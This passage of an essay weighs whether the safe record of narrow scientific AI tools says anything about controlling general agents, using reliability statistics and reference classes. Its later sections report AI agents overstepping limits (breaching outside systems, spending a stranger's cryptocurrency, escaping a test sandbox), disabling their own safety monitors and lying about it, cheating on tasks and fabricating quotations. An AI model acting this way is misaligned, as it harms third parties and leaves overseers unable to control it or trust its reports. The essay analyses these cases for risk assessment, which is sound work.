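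Epoch's tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, for which a model has to gather context and use tools. In October the previous pair of leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average on such tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which describes the October test, suggests three reasons why benchmark scores can mislead. Benchmark designers often want to compare new models with older ones, so they do not measure them against people. They favour tasks that are easy to grade. And companies sometimes train their models specifically to do well on the benchmark.

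These are the tasks of one small organisation, and another employer might get better or worse results. Still, the three reasons help to explain which records carry over to new settings. In the protein competition, AlphaFold had to predict the shapes of proteins chosen by the organisers. Biologists now use it for almost exactly the same task, so its score was a good guide to how it would do on other proteins. No test matches the use that closely for an AI that is supposed to do most kinds of office work.

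### What a clean record proves

Statisticians have a standard way to bound the failure rate of a system that has never failed. Suppose it has worked *n* times in a row and each use independently has the same chance *p* of failure. The probability of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability drops to 5%, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*. After 1,000 successes, the bound is about 0.3%. If the failure rate were higher than that, a clean record would have been less than 5% likely.

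The 3/*n* formula requires a great deal of evidence when disasters are rare. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a rate of about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles for American drivers. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death before the upper bound fell to that rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that the car and the driving conditions must also stay the same throughout, so strictly, a software update halfway through would restart the count.

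The other formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives the chance that the next use fails. It starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates on the record. The result is the average of *p*, weighted by how well each value explains the successes:

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

After 1,000 successes, the chance that the next use fails is about 0.1%. By the same reasoning, the chance that the next *m* uses all succeed after *n* successes is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). With 1,000 successes, that is 50% for the next 1,000 uses and 0.1% for the next million. A record that looks long for a laboratory tool is therefore short for a product that millions of people use every day.

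Both formulas hold only if the next use comes from the same population as the earlier ones. A new system may not. Suppose an old system has succeeded 1,000 times. There is an 80% chance that the new one fails in the same way and at the same rate, and a 20% chance that it is of another kind, which fails 10% of the time. The chance that the new system fails on its first use is

0.8 × 1/(*n* + 2) + 0.2 × 0.1

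which comes to 2.1%. Almost all of it is from the second term, which does not contain *n*.

| Successes of the old system | 95% upper bound on its failure rate | Chance its next use fails (Laplace) | Chance the new system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 0.98% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.10% | 2.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.0001% | 2.0% |

A thousand times more evidence about the old system lowers the forecast for the new one by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A good reason to cut the 20% doubt about whether the two systems are alike to 10% would lower the forecast much more, to 1.1%. So the most useful evidence is about whether the systems are alike, and the old system's successes can't provide it.

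Trying out the new system also helps a lot. If it works 20 times in a row, the probability that it is of the other kind drops from 20% to 3%, and the chance that the next use fails drops to 0.4%. Those 20 trials are stronger evidence here than 999,000 further successes of the old system, because the other kind fails often. If it failed once in 100 uses, 20 successful trials would only reduce the probability that the new system is of that kind from 20% to 17%. If it failed once in a million uses, but disastrously, no practical number of trials would be likely to reveal it.

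### Starting from partial beliefs

The 80% and 20% in this example are made up, and a regulator would want to know where such numbers come from. Engineers who assess software for reactors, trains and cars have the same problem. To use Bayes' rule in the ordinary way, they must first give a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can defend all of those probabilities.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires much less. The assessor states only what they can justify, for example that they are 75% confident the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. Many complete sets of beliefs are consistent with that statement, and the assessor reports the most pessimistic conclusion that any of them would give after testing.

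Suppose the regulator requires a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000. The worst case then puts the assessor's 75% on a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 25% on a rate just above 1 in 10,000. A system of the second sort breaks the requirement but is still good enough to survive many tests. After *n* tests without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the requirement is at least

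0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ ÷ [0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + 0.25 × (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ]

This is 88% after 10,000 tests and 98.6% after 35,000.

The initial 75% has to come from something other than the tests, such as mathematical checks of the code, the quality of the development process or experience with similar systems. If the assessor started with no confidence, the formula would still give zero after any number of successes. For transformative AI, experience with narrow tools is one candidate, but the assessor would have to argue that the systems are similar before counting any successes.

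The same method can be used to predict future performance. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the lowest justifiable probability that software will get through its next *m* uses without failing. If an assessor began 90% confident that the failure rate was at most 1 in 10,000 and has since seen 1,000 successes, this lower bound is 88% for the next 1,000 uses but only 34% for the next 10,000. The 88% is much higher than Laplace's 50%, entirely because of what the assessor believed beforehand.

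### When a perfect record lowers confidence

All of these calculations treat the tests as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes an assessor who is a little unsure about this and allows a small probability that successes come in clusters. The assessor's confidence at first grows almost as it would without the doubt, but then it peaks and falls towards zero with further successes.

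The table applies this idea to the 75% example by adding a 5% chance that the successes cluster so strongly that even a bad system would almost certainly pass every test.

| Tests without a failure | Lowest justifiable confidence, tests certainly independent | Lowest justifiable confidence, 5% chance of clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 35,000 | 98.6% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
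| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The decline happens because even a good system should fail occasionally in a long series of tests. One that fails once in 100,000 uses should fail about ten times in a million tests, and has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of never failing. So a million successes would be very unlikely even for a system that comfortably meets the requirement. An unreliable system in a faulty test would explain them much better. The tests might all be easy, or the software that checks the answers might be missing the failures. With complete clustering, a system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 uses has a 99.99% chance of a perfect score, however long the tests go on.

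This is the most pessimistic reading that the evidence allows, and assessors can avoid it if they have good reason to think that the tests are hard and the checker works. Salako and Zhao also describe an exception. If the software might be free of faults, that possibility explains any number of successes, and confidence never falls. An assessor who starts 70% sure that a simple reactor shutdown system is fault-free, with the same 5% doubt about clustering, can approach 93% confidence in it. Salako and Zhao don't extend this exception to self-driving cars, which depend on machine learning and will certainly have some faults, as will any large AI model today.

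In Salako and Zhao's calculations for self-driving cars, a few early failures make a long run of later successes more believable, because they show that the tests can catch a failure. Confidence can then rise towards certainty, though this takes much more driving. The mixed record of AI-discovered drugs has the same advantage. Trials exposed weak drugs such as REC-994 and unsafe ones such as SGR-2921, so a drug that passes the same kind of trial has passed a test that we know can catch such problems.

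The level of detail in the record also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study the part of a self-driving car that decides whether to overrule the planned manoeuvre. It can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If there have been no failures, a log that separates these two types is no more useful than one that only counts failures, but after one failure the two logs can lead to very different conclusions.

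An assessor with the cruder log can return to 95% confidence after enough further successes. One who knows the type of failure may never do so, if they thought beforehand that a good system might almost never fail in that way. The cruder log can therefore support a claim of safety that the full facts would not, even when the assessor interprets it cautiously. Most lists of AI successes are cruder still, because they leave out the failures.

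An AI agent's decisions are also harder to check than predictions, because the agent changes the situation that people would use to judge them. AlphaFold's predictions do not change the protein, so a laboratory can check them later. But if a self-driving car brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome does not show that it needed to brake, so engineers have to simulate what would have happened otherwise.

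### Replacing a system with a better one

Companies often argue that a new system is safe because it improves on an old one with a good record. Some standards don't allow this argument. Under IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard for electronic systems, past use counts as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are unchanged. Salako and colleagues think this is too strict, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. They think a change makes the old record somewhat less relevant, but that it is hard to work out how much less.

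Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, start with the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse than the old. Call this confidence *c* and suppose we know that the old system's failure rate is *p*. Before anyone tests the new system, its expected failure rate could be as high as

1 − (1 − *p*) × *c*

If the old system fails 0.1% of the time and the assessor is 90% confident that the replacement is no worse, the replacement's chance of failure could be as high as 10.1%. With 99% confidence, it could be as high as 1.1%. These figures are high because the assessor has not said how bad the replacement would be if it were worse, so the calculation uses the worst case, in which it fails every time.

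A little testing of the new system removes most of this pessimism. Suppose the assessor is also only 99% sure that the old system's rate is 0.1% or lower. The worst-case rate for the new system is then about 11% before testing, 0.5% after ten successes and 0.104% after 1,000. It never goes below 0.1%, however many tests the new system passes, because the assessor has not claimed that the old system might be any better than that. To get a lower figure, the assessor needs some reason to believe that the old system's rate was below 0.1%, or even that the system was free of faults.

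Littlewood and colleagues also found that a seemingly cautious way to assess a new system can be too optimistic. Suppose someone is certain that the new system is at least as good as the old one, so they start from the old system's estimated failure rates and update on tests of the new system. The old estimates put some probability on terrible failure rates, which a few successful tests soon rule out. But if the old system was terrible, the new one might be merely mediocre, so that it passes the tests and still fails occasionally.

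In one example, the old system's average estimated failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 successes by the new system, the cautious estimate of its failure rate is 26 in a million. Starting directly from the old system's estimates gives about 9 in a million, about a third as much.

The value of *c* depends on the reason for thinking the new system is better, and Salako and colleagues consider several. If engineers add an independent safety monitor, the argument is strong, because the new system should fail only in cases where the old one also failed. If they fix a known bug, the system probably improves, but fixes sometimes introduce new bugs. If the new system came from a better process, the argument is weaker still, because a good process can produce an unusually bad product.

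A new generation of AI models is most like the last of these cases. Developers train it with newer methods and more computing power, and any improvement they can point to is mostly in the process. This reasoning might support a modest claim about the next version of AlphaFold, which will do much the same job for similar users. It does not support much of a claim about a general agent, because Littlewood and colleagues' method assumes that the job and the surroundings stay the same. An agent that runs a company would be a different system from AlphaFold, doing a different job in different surroundings.

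### Moving the same system somewhere new

Littlewood and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies when the system stays the same and its surroundings change. The assessor then needs confidence that the new conditions are no harder than the old. Their example of how this can go wrong is the inertial platform, a unit that tracks a rocket's motion, which engineers reused from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5. Ariane 4 had flown successfully for years, but Ariane 5's flight path produced larger sideways speeds than Ariane 4's had, and the old software could not handle them. Ariane 5 broke up within a minute of its first launch, in June 1996.

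A recent calculation for self-driving cars shows how much of a good record carries over to easier conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive the same roads in summer with the same software. Difficult situations, such as rain or glare in heavy traffic, make up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving, so they assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. They also assume 80% confidence that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 situations in each season, and they want to claim that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 in summer.

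After 200 summer situations without a failure, the lowest justifiable confidence in that claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer ones would. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, up to a limit that depends on the assessor's starting beliefs.

So when the same car in the same city moves to easier conditions, its record counts for about an eighth of its full weight. The fraction depends on the assumptions, and greater confidence that summer is safer would raise it. But this is a very favourable case. The old record counts only if we can assume the new conditions are no worse, and someone moving the car from summer to winter could not assume that. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes, such as updates, for later work.

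### Which past cases to compare with

One way to use evidence from several older systems is to treat them and the new one as products of the same process. The older systems' failures show how good the products of that process usually are, and that estimate also applies to the new system. Engineers in the nuclear industry have used such models. Littlewood and colleagues object that it is often hard to show that the systems belong in the same group, especially with software, because the same type of control system may face quite different demands in different industries.

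This is a case of the *reference class problem*. Any forecast from past cases depends on which group of cases, or *reference class*, the forecaster chooses, and one event belongs to many groups. For a fifty-year-old smoker who runs marathons, the statistics for fifty-year-olds, smokers and runners give different life expectancies. The logician John Venn discussed the problem in the nineteenth century, and in the twentieth the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. The same problem came up with the Phase 1 results of AI-discovered drugs, because there is no agreed industry average to compare them with.

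For transformative AI the choice matters much more, because the available classes differ in what they suggest about control. At least three have supporters.

Someone who regards transformative AI as a software tool will compare it with spreadsheets, chess programs and AlphaFold. Tools like these have been useful, their owners have been able to switch them off, and their failures have mostly been fixable bugs. If the comparison holds, we should expect large benefits wherever a task is well defined, little trouble with control, and misuse that resembles today's computer crime.

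It could also be a *general-purpose technology*, economists' term for an invention that spreads through most industries and leads to many others, such as steam power or electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor make this comparison, which suggests very large benefits that take decades to arrive, with accidents along the way that lead to new rules. Some countries and companies would gain long before others. Power stations do not resist being shut down, but a society can become so dependent on electricity that shutting them down is no longer realistic.

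Others think that transformative AI would be a new kind of agent, able to form plans and carry them out better than people can. The closest past case is the rise of humans, which left the future of most large animals dependent on human choices. That precedent is discouraging for whoever is less capable, but it differs in one important respect, because the other animals did not design, train or test humans first. Dogs, which people bred to be useful and friendly, are a more hopeful comparison, though unlike such an AI they are less capable than their owners.

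The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has in effect been choosing between the last two classes. Its average forecast of AI's importance by 2040 was just above the score for electricity and well below that for the rise of humans. The average could hide a disagreement between people who expect AI to matter about as much as electricity and people who expect it to matter much more or much less.

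Invented numbers can illustrate how the choice of description affects the forecast. Suppose the chance that people permanently lose control of transformative AI is 0.1% if it is a software tool, 1% if it is a general-purpose technology and 20% if it is a new kind of agent. The forecast is then the average of these chances, weighted by how probable each description is.

| Probability it is a tool | Probability it is a general-purpose technology | Probability it is a new kind of agent | Forecast chance of losing control |
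|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.7% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 10.3% |

The three forecasters in the table can agree on every fact about AlphaFold, the drug trials and the Lean proofs, and on how dangerous each kind of AI would be, yet their risk estimates still differ by a factor of about 15. Most of the risk in the second and third rows comes from the last description.

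Another narrow success would do little to reduce the disagreement, because all three descriptions lead us to expect good specialised tools by now. The Bayes factor between them is therefore close to 1.

Reichenbach's advice does not settle the matter either, because the narrowest class that contains transformative AI has no past cases, and every class with good statistics includes things very unlike it. A forecaster can instead ask why each group of past cases turned out as it did. People have kept control of software tools partly because the tools did one job, stopped when they had finished and had no plans of their own. Their safety record carries over to more powerful AI only as far as that AI has the same features.

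## What narrow tools leave untested

The fear of losing control of powerful AI depends on a few features that today's scientific tools mostly lack. The AI would pursue goals over long periods and act without approval. It might recognise when people are testing it, or influence its own oversight. Very many copies of it would be running, and some of its errors would be impossible to undo.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) lists eight properties relevant to loss of control, including agency, persuasion, self-preservation and strategic deception. Bengio and colleagues add that dangerous abilities would lead to loss of control only if the system also had a tendency to use them harmfully and people deployed it somewhere that gave it the opportunity. A protein-structure predictor lacks all three, so its safe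 record cannot show which absence kept people safe.

### Why the features matter

A system that works towards a goal for weeks will meet obstacles, which may include a person who wants to change the goal. Continuing to run, gathering resources and resisting interference help with almost any long-term goal. Uuk and colleagues use "power-seeking" to mean this behaviour, which does not require a desire for power itself. The argument does not apply to a tool that answers one question and stops.

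If a person approves each step, a bad plan wastes only the reviewer's time, but an agent that acts directly can do harm before anyone can intervene.

Safety testing assumes that a system will behave roughly the same way outside a test as inside it. A system that can recognise tests may not, which would make the tests less useful. An agent that can delete logs, or persuade the person who reads them, could also make its own safety record unreliable.

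Copies of one model share its faults. If a company hires 1,000 people, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously dishonest, it will usually have none, one or two such people, among hundreds of honest colleagues who may notice. If it instead runs 1,000 copies of a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious hidden fault, the average number of faulty workers is the same, but either all of the copies have the fault or none do, including the copies that check the others' work. Bengio and colleagues warn of such correlated failures, though they found little evidence of them in deployed systems.

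Errors that nobody can undo are a problem because people usually make technology safe by fixing what went wrong the last time.

| Feature | Protein-structure predictor | Drug-design model | Does success test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues goals over long periods | No, one prediction per request | Hardly, it searches for molecules that fit a target people chose | No |
| Acts without approval | No, a researcher decides what to do next | No, chemists choose which molecules to make | No |
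| Recognises tests | No | No | No |
| Influences its own oversight | No | Very little, though it may exploit errors in the program that scores its designs | Barely |
| Runs in very many copies | Millions of people use the same predictions | Usually used by a few companies | Partly, for shared errors |
| Makes errors that cannot be undone | Rarely, since laboratories can check | Possibly, once patients take the drug | Partly, with trials in between |

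The entries other than a plain "no" deserve some weight. If AlphaFold were systematically wrong about one type of protein, every researcher who relied on it could make the same mistake. Biologists have coped well with sharing one model, which is mild evidence that people can manage this risk when they can check the answers.

Drug-design models also show a simple form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without achieving the intended goal. Many of them search for molecules that score well on another program's estimate of a property, such as how tightly a molecule binds. When the estimate is wrong, the search may settle on a molecule that scores well only because of the error. Chemists find out when they make the molecule and it does not work. The model has no way to hide that failure from them, but an agent with access to the laboratory's records might.

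Improvement also affects narrow tools and agents differently. A scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025 explained why in a brief on AI agents, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. A system that does not seek goals fails because it lacks knowledge or makes a random mistake, and better training usually reduces such failures. But if a capable agent is pursuing the wrong goal, making it better at planning can make the problem worse. AlphaFold has become more reliable as it has improved. Anyone who expects the same of agents is assuming that their goals are right.

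Whether general-purpose AI has these dangerous properties is a separate question, and the evidence on it is not very good. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and rated loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence points towards the risk but has serious flaws. They do not offer the label as a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds to think its results would hold in real use. The review covers only systems up to mid-2025, and models have advanced a great deal since.

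### The filter between a molecule and a patient

Many people have the chance to reject an AI-designed molecule before it reaches patients. In the United States, a company must send its preclinical results to the FDA, which can block the first human trial, and an independent ethics board must approve the trial plan. The company can also stop during the trials, as Schrödinger did after two patients died. This process removes both harmful and useless drugs, though most of those that never win approval are useless rather than harmful.

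When an approved drug turns out to be safe, the design tool is only part of the reason, and it can be a small part. Suppose 10% of the candidates from a good design tool are harmful, compared with 50% from a poor one, and trials and regulators catch 99% of the harmful candidates and approve all the others. Then 0.11% of the approved drugs from the good tool would be harmful, compared with 0.99% of those from the poor tool.

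Now suppose 20 approved drugs from one of these tools all prove harmless. This would happen with 98% probability for the good tool and 82% for the poor one, a Bayes factor of only 1.2. If we had instead examined 20 candidates before the filter and found them all harmless, the Bayes factor would have been more than 100,000. The trial results of all a design tool's candidates are therefore far better evidence of its quality than the safety of its approved drugs.

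If the two tools' molecules went straight to patients, 10% or 50% of the drugs would be harmful, depending on the tool. People who cite safe AI-designed medicines as a sign that powerful AI will be safe are assuming that powerful AI will have something like the screening that keeps harmful drugs from patients.

The filter suits drugs partly for reasons that do not apply to AI. A molecule is the same in the trial as in the pharmacy, and it cannot recognise a trial. But developers update AI models after testing them, and users connect the models to new tools. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests.

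Drug companies can also run a realistic test on a few volunteers. Uuk and colleagues point out that a realistic test of AI's most dangerous properties may be too risky for responsible researchers to run. Researchers can't test whether a system would escape all human control by first letting it try on a small group of people. Harm can also occur during testing, as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation in 2026.

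### The checks on frontier AI

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models. In the United States, the main check on them is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.)

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection that the signatories agreed to. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that the models do not break into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator should each check that these controls work, and an independent board committee should see that the company fixes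 any problems.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House announced the schedule on 3 December. Each company is to have its internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by the same day. Because the auditors are due a month before the standards, they could help to improve them, but a company can also announce an auditor before settling what the auditor will measure.

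The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories did not choose a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass different audits. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A presidential order in June had already set up government reviews of frontier models before release, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes these as voluntary too.

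A drug company has to persuade the FDA before it can sell a drug. But if an auditor finds a serious fault in an AI model, the accord lets the company that built it decide what to do. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI goes further by listing loss of control among four systemic risks that companies must assess and reduce. However, Uuk and colleagues' review suggests that assessors have few reliable tests.

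Waiting for a disaster before regulating is a worse plan for AI than for drugs, because AI's worst errors may be impossible to undo. Defenders of the accord can point out that drug regulation grew in stages, and the signatories said that their measures might eventually become law. But the United States did not require proof that drugs work until 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad.

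Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity learned to manage risk through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards. She warns that these methods may fall short as AI agents become more autonomous and harder to monitor. Incident reporting alone would need wide cooperation, because no single organisation or country sees enough AI failures to identify every pattern, according to the panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

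### Misuse

Drug approval protects patients from a company's mistakes but does little against people who intend harm, because they do not apply for approval. A model that helps chemists find molecules with strong effects on the body could also help someone who wants to hurt people.

Misuse does not require general or autonomous AI. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that loss of control depends on AGI, but great skill in one dangerous field is enough for a catastrophe. On this view, if AI keeps improving unevenly, the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre at everything else.

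Bengio and colleagues describe why governments find this hard to prevent. Some abilities that could help an attacker are also useful in medical research. Most AI tools for biology are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run them, so developers cannot monitor every use or take them back. General-purpose agents can now also operate some specialised tools for people who lack the training to use them. Researchers do not know how much this adds to the risk, and some experts think equipment, materials and practical skill remain serious barriers.

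The good record of these tools comes mostly from use by professional scientists. Wider access brings different users, which changes the conditions the tools operate in. The successes are also slightly bad news about misuse, because they show that the tools' abilities are real.

### Drexler's bounded services

The gaps in the record matter less if powerful AI turns out to lack these features too. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that very capable AI need not be an agent with its own goals. He expects "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform limited tasks. Together they could do everything people want from AGI, including building new services.

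His main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need a deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but it would still take in one text, produce another and stop. Knowing a lot about the world does not give a system aims in it. Developers would also train it to translate well with limited time and computing power. Using some of that power to acquire more servers would make it less efficient, so training would tend to remove that behaviour.

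Drexler argues that AI research consists of separate tasks, such as designing algorithms and testing them, and that separate tools could automate each one. AI could then improve very quickly without any single system that keeps rewriting itself, which is where many people expect the danger to come from.

Drexler applies the same reasoning to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer steals resources and kidnaps people to experiment on. He answers that cancer research is many different jobs, which different systems would do. The law already requires human oversight of experiments on people, so oversight is "part of the task". That oversight would stay in place, and AI could help people carry it out, for example by describing what a research proposal would mean for patients.

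If Drexler is right, the record of narrow tools is much more relevant. In the invented forecast from earlier, transformative AI had a 20% chance of being a new kind of agent and a 40% chance of being a software tool. If Drexler persuaded someone to change these to 1% and 60%, their estimate of the chance of losing control would fall from 4.4% to 0.7%. AlphaFold shows that a bounded service can be extremely good at its job, but most of this reassurance comes from Drexler's argument about how people will build AI.

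Events since 2019 fit Drexler's forecast only partly. He expected broad ability to come from combining more specialised systems, and agents do now call on specialised tools, but a single general-purpose model wrote the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Drexler could answer that he limits the task and not the system's knowledge, so a general model that does one job and stops still counts as a bounded service. His model would cover an agent that spends an hour repairing a program, but not one told to make as much money as possible, indefinitely. Drexler says that agents of the second kind present particularly difficult problems.

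### Keeping systems narrow on purpose

Developers could also choose to build only bounded systems. People can check such a system's work before acting on it, and they can replace it without stopping everything else. Drexler lists several ways to limit a system even if nobody understands its inner workings. Developers can restrict the information it receives, keep the model small, or reset it to a saved state between jobs so that it carries nothing over. They can also have independently built systems criticise each other's proposals, although this would work less well if they were all copies of the same model.

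Society would give up little by doing this if narrow tools can deliver most of the medical benefits, as Javorsky believes, but it could give up a lot if Barnett is right that general agents will do far more.

The obvious objection is that the leading companies are building general agents. *Transformer* notes that the prospect of AGI helps to justify their huge valuations. Drexler expected weak incentives to build such agents because he thought they would offer little that services could not. But he also predicted that someone would build AGI "unless actively prevented", because so many people wanted it. The second prediction looks more accurate today. An agent that does a whole job saves its owner the work of connecting several tools, so companies have a reason to prefer it even if the tools are safer.

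A tool can also gradually stop being narrow without anyone deciding that it should. Drexler concedes that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. A developer can give a tool memory, then internet access, then longer tasks, and each change may look small. Several bounded services that depend on each other might also start to behave like an agent that nobody designed.

Training can have a similar effect. Suppose a company trains a programming assistant only on immediate results, and discovers weeks later that some of the programs it wrote hid their errors. If the company adds those cases to the training data, it then judges the assistant by what happens over weeks. The assistant may learn not to hide errors, or to hide them from the later checks as well. The second possibility is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while weak and turns on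 people once it is strong enough.

A company that kept its systems narrow could lose business to competitors that did not, so a policy of keeping AI narrow would probably have to bind all the leading developers. None of the White House accord's four layers limits how general or autonomous a model may be.

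## What the behaviour of general-purpose AI adds

Since the leading companies are building general agents, the behaviour of today's agents is much better evidence about whether humans will control transformative AI than anything AlphaFold has done. Language models and the agents built on them already do some things that narrow tools don't, such as pursue goals over many steps and act without approval. The same companies will probably build their successors, largely with the same methods. A company first trains a model to predict text, then rewards it for good results on tasks (*reinforcement learning*).

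The behaviour of general-purpose AI can move a forecast a long way in either direction. As an illustration, suppose we started with a 50% probability that powerful AI will be hard to control, and that the chance of seeing agents act against their developers' wishes by now was 90% if it will be hard and 50% if it will be easy. Agents have acted this way, which gives a Bayes factor of 1.8 and raises the probability that control will be hard to 64%. If none had, the probability would have fallen to 17%. AlphaFold's success was equally likely in both cases, so it left the probability at 50%.

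### Wide use and the case for optimism

Huge numbers of people use chatbots to write, program and ask for advice, and no chatbot is known to have caused a catastrophe. This is strong evidence against frequent catastrophes but much weaker evidence against rare ones. If chatbots failed at a rate that would cause an average of one catastrophe a year at last year's level of use, there would still have been a 37% chance of a year without one. If use then grew tenfold, the same failure rate per use would cause an average of ten catastrophes a year.

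In late 2025 some optimists went further and argued that alignment was mostly working and would keep working by default. Older theories predicted that heavy training on imperfect rewards would give AI goals that nobody wanted. The optimists observed that models had become better at following their developers' intentions even as companies applied more reinforcement learning.

Several alarming results have been explained as misunderstandings. In one experiment, Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, had a model act as a stock trader whose colleagues were pressing for profits. The model made an illegal trade on inside information and covered it up. But the behaviour almost vanished when the instructions strongly discouraged it, which suggests the model had inferred that its managers wanted the trade.

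The optimists also pointed to the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. They argued that these models were too weak to hide a plot while reasoning in writing, yet nobody had found one planning to take over the world. Lie detection also seemed to help. In 2025, Cundy and Gleave cut a model's rate of lying from 25% to 5% by training it against a detector that looked for signs of lying in the model's internal activity.

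Other users had worse experiences with the same models. One asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document. ChatGPT could not read the file properly and made the quotations up, and when he asked for real ones, it made up more. Some people called this an ordinary error, because a model that invents a quotation will invent a plausible one. The user thought it was worse, because the invented quotations were exactly what he had hoped to find and ChatGPT had not told him about the problem with the file.

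Clear instructions do not always work either. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, even when it was instructed to say if a task was impossible.

### What OpenAI's agents did

The cases that OpenAI has published since then are more serious, because they involve other people's systems. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under a new disclosure framework, which came out in September 2026. A month later the total was 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The cases ran from January to 6 October, but most were in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later.

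The four cases added in October all happened in June:

- An agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused its request. OpenAI rated this case critical.
- Another agent, which was supposed to look up public information, changed an organisation's internal systems. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* adds that it downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and did not tell its evaluators. OpenAI rated this case critical too.
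- A third found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to complete a task.
- A fourth connected to the internet from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, and carried on after its task had ended.

In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of this until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

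Agents have also interfered with their own oversight. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes two coding jobs in October. One agent was told not to send messages on the workplace chat app and took this as permission to switch off safety alerts meant for OpenAI's security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI also found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

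These cases are an unknown fraction of the total. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI has told more than a hundred organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The company is still reviewing about 50 petabytes of records, which will take months.

The clustering in May and June is therefore hard to interpret. Agents may have behaved better after June, or OpenAI may not yet have found the later cases. OpenAI has also blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring, so tighter controls could explain a fall in incidents even if the agents' tendencies have not changed. We would also need to know how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, which would probably make the failure rate look very small.

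### What the incidents are evidence of

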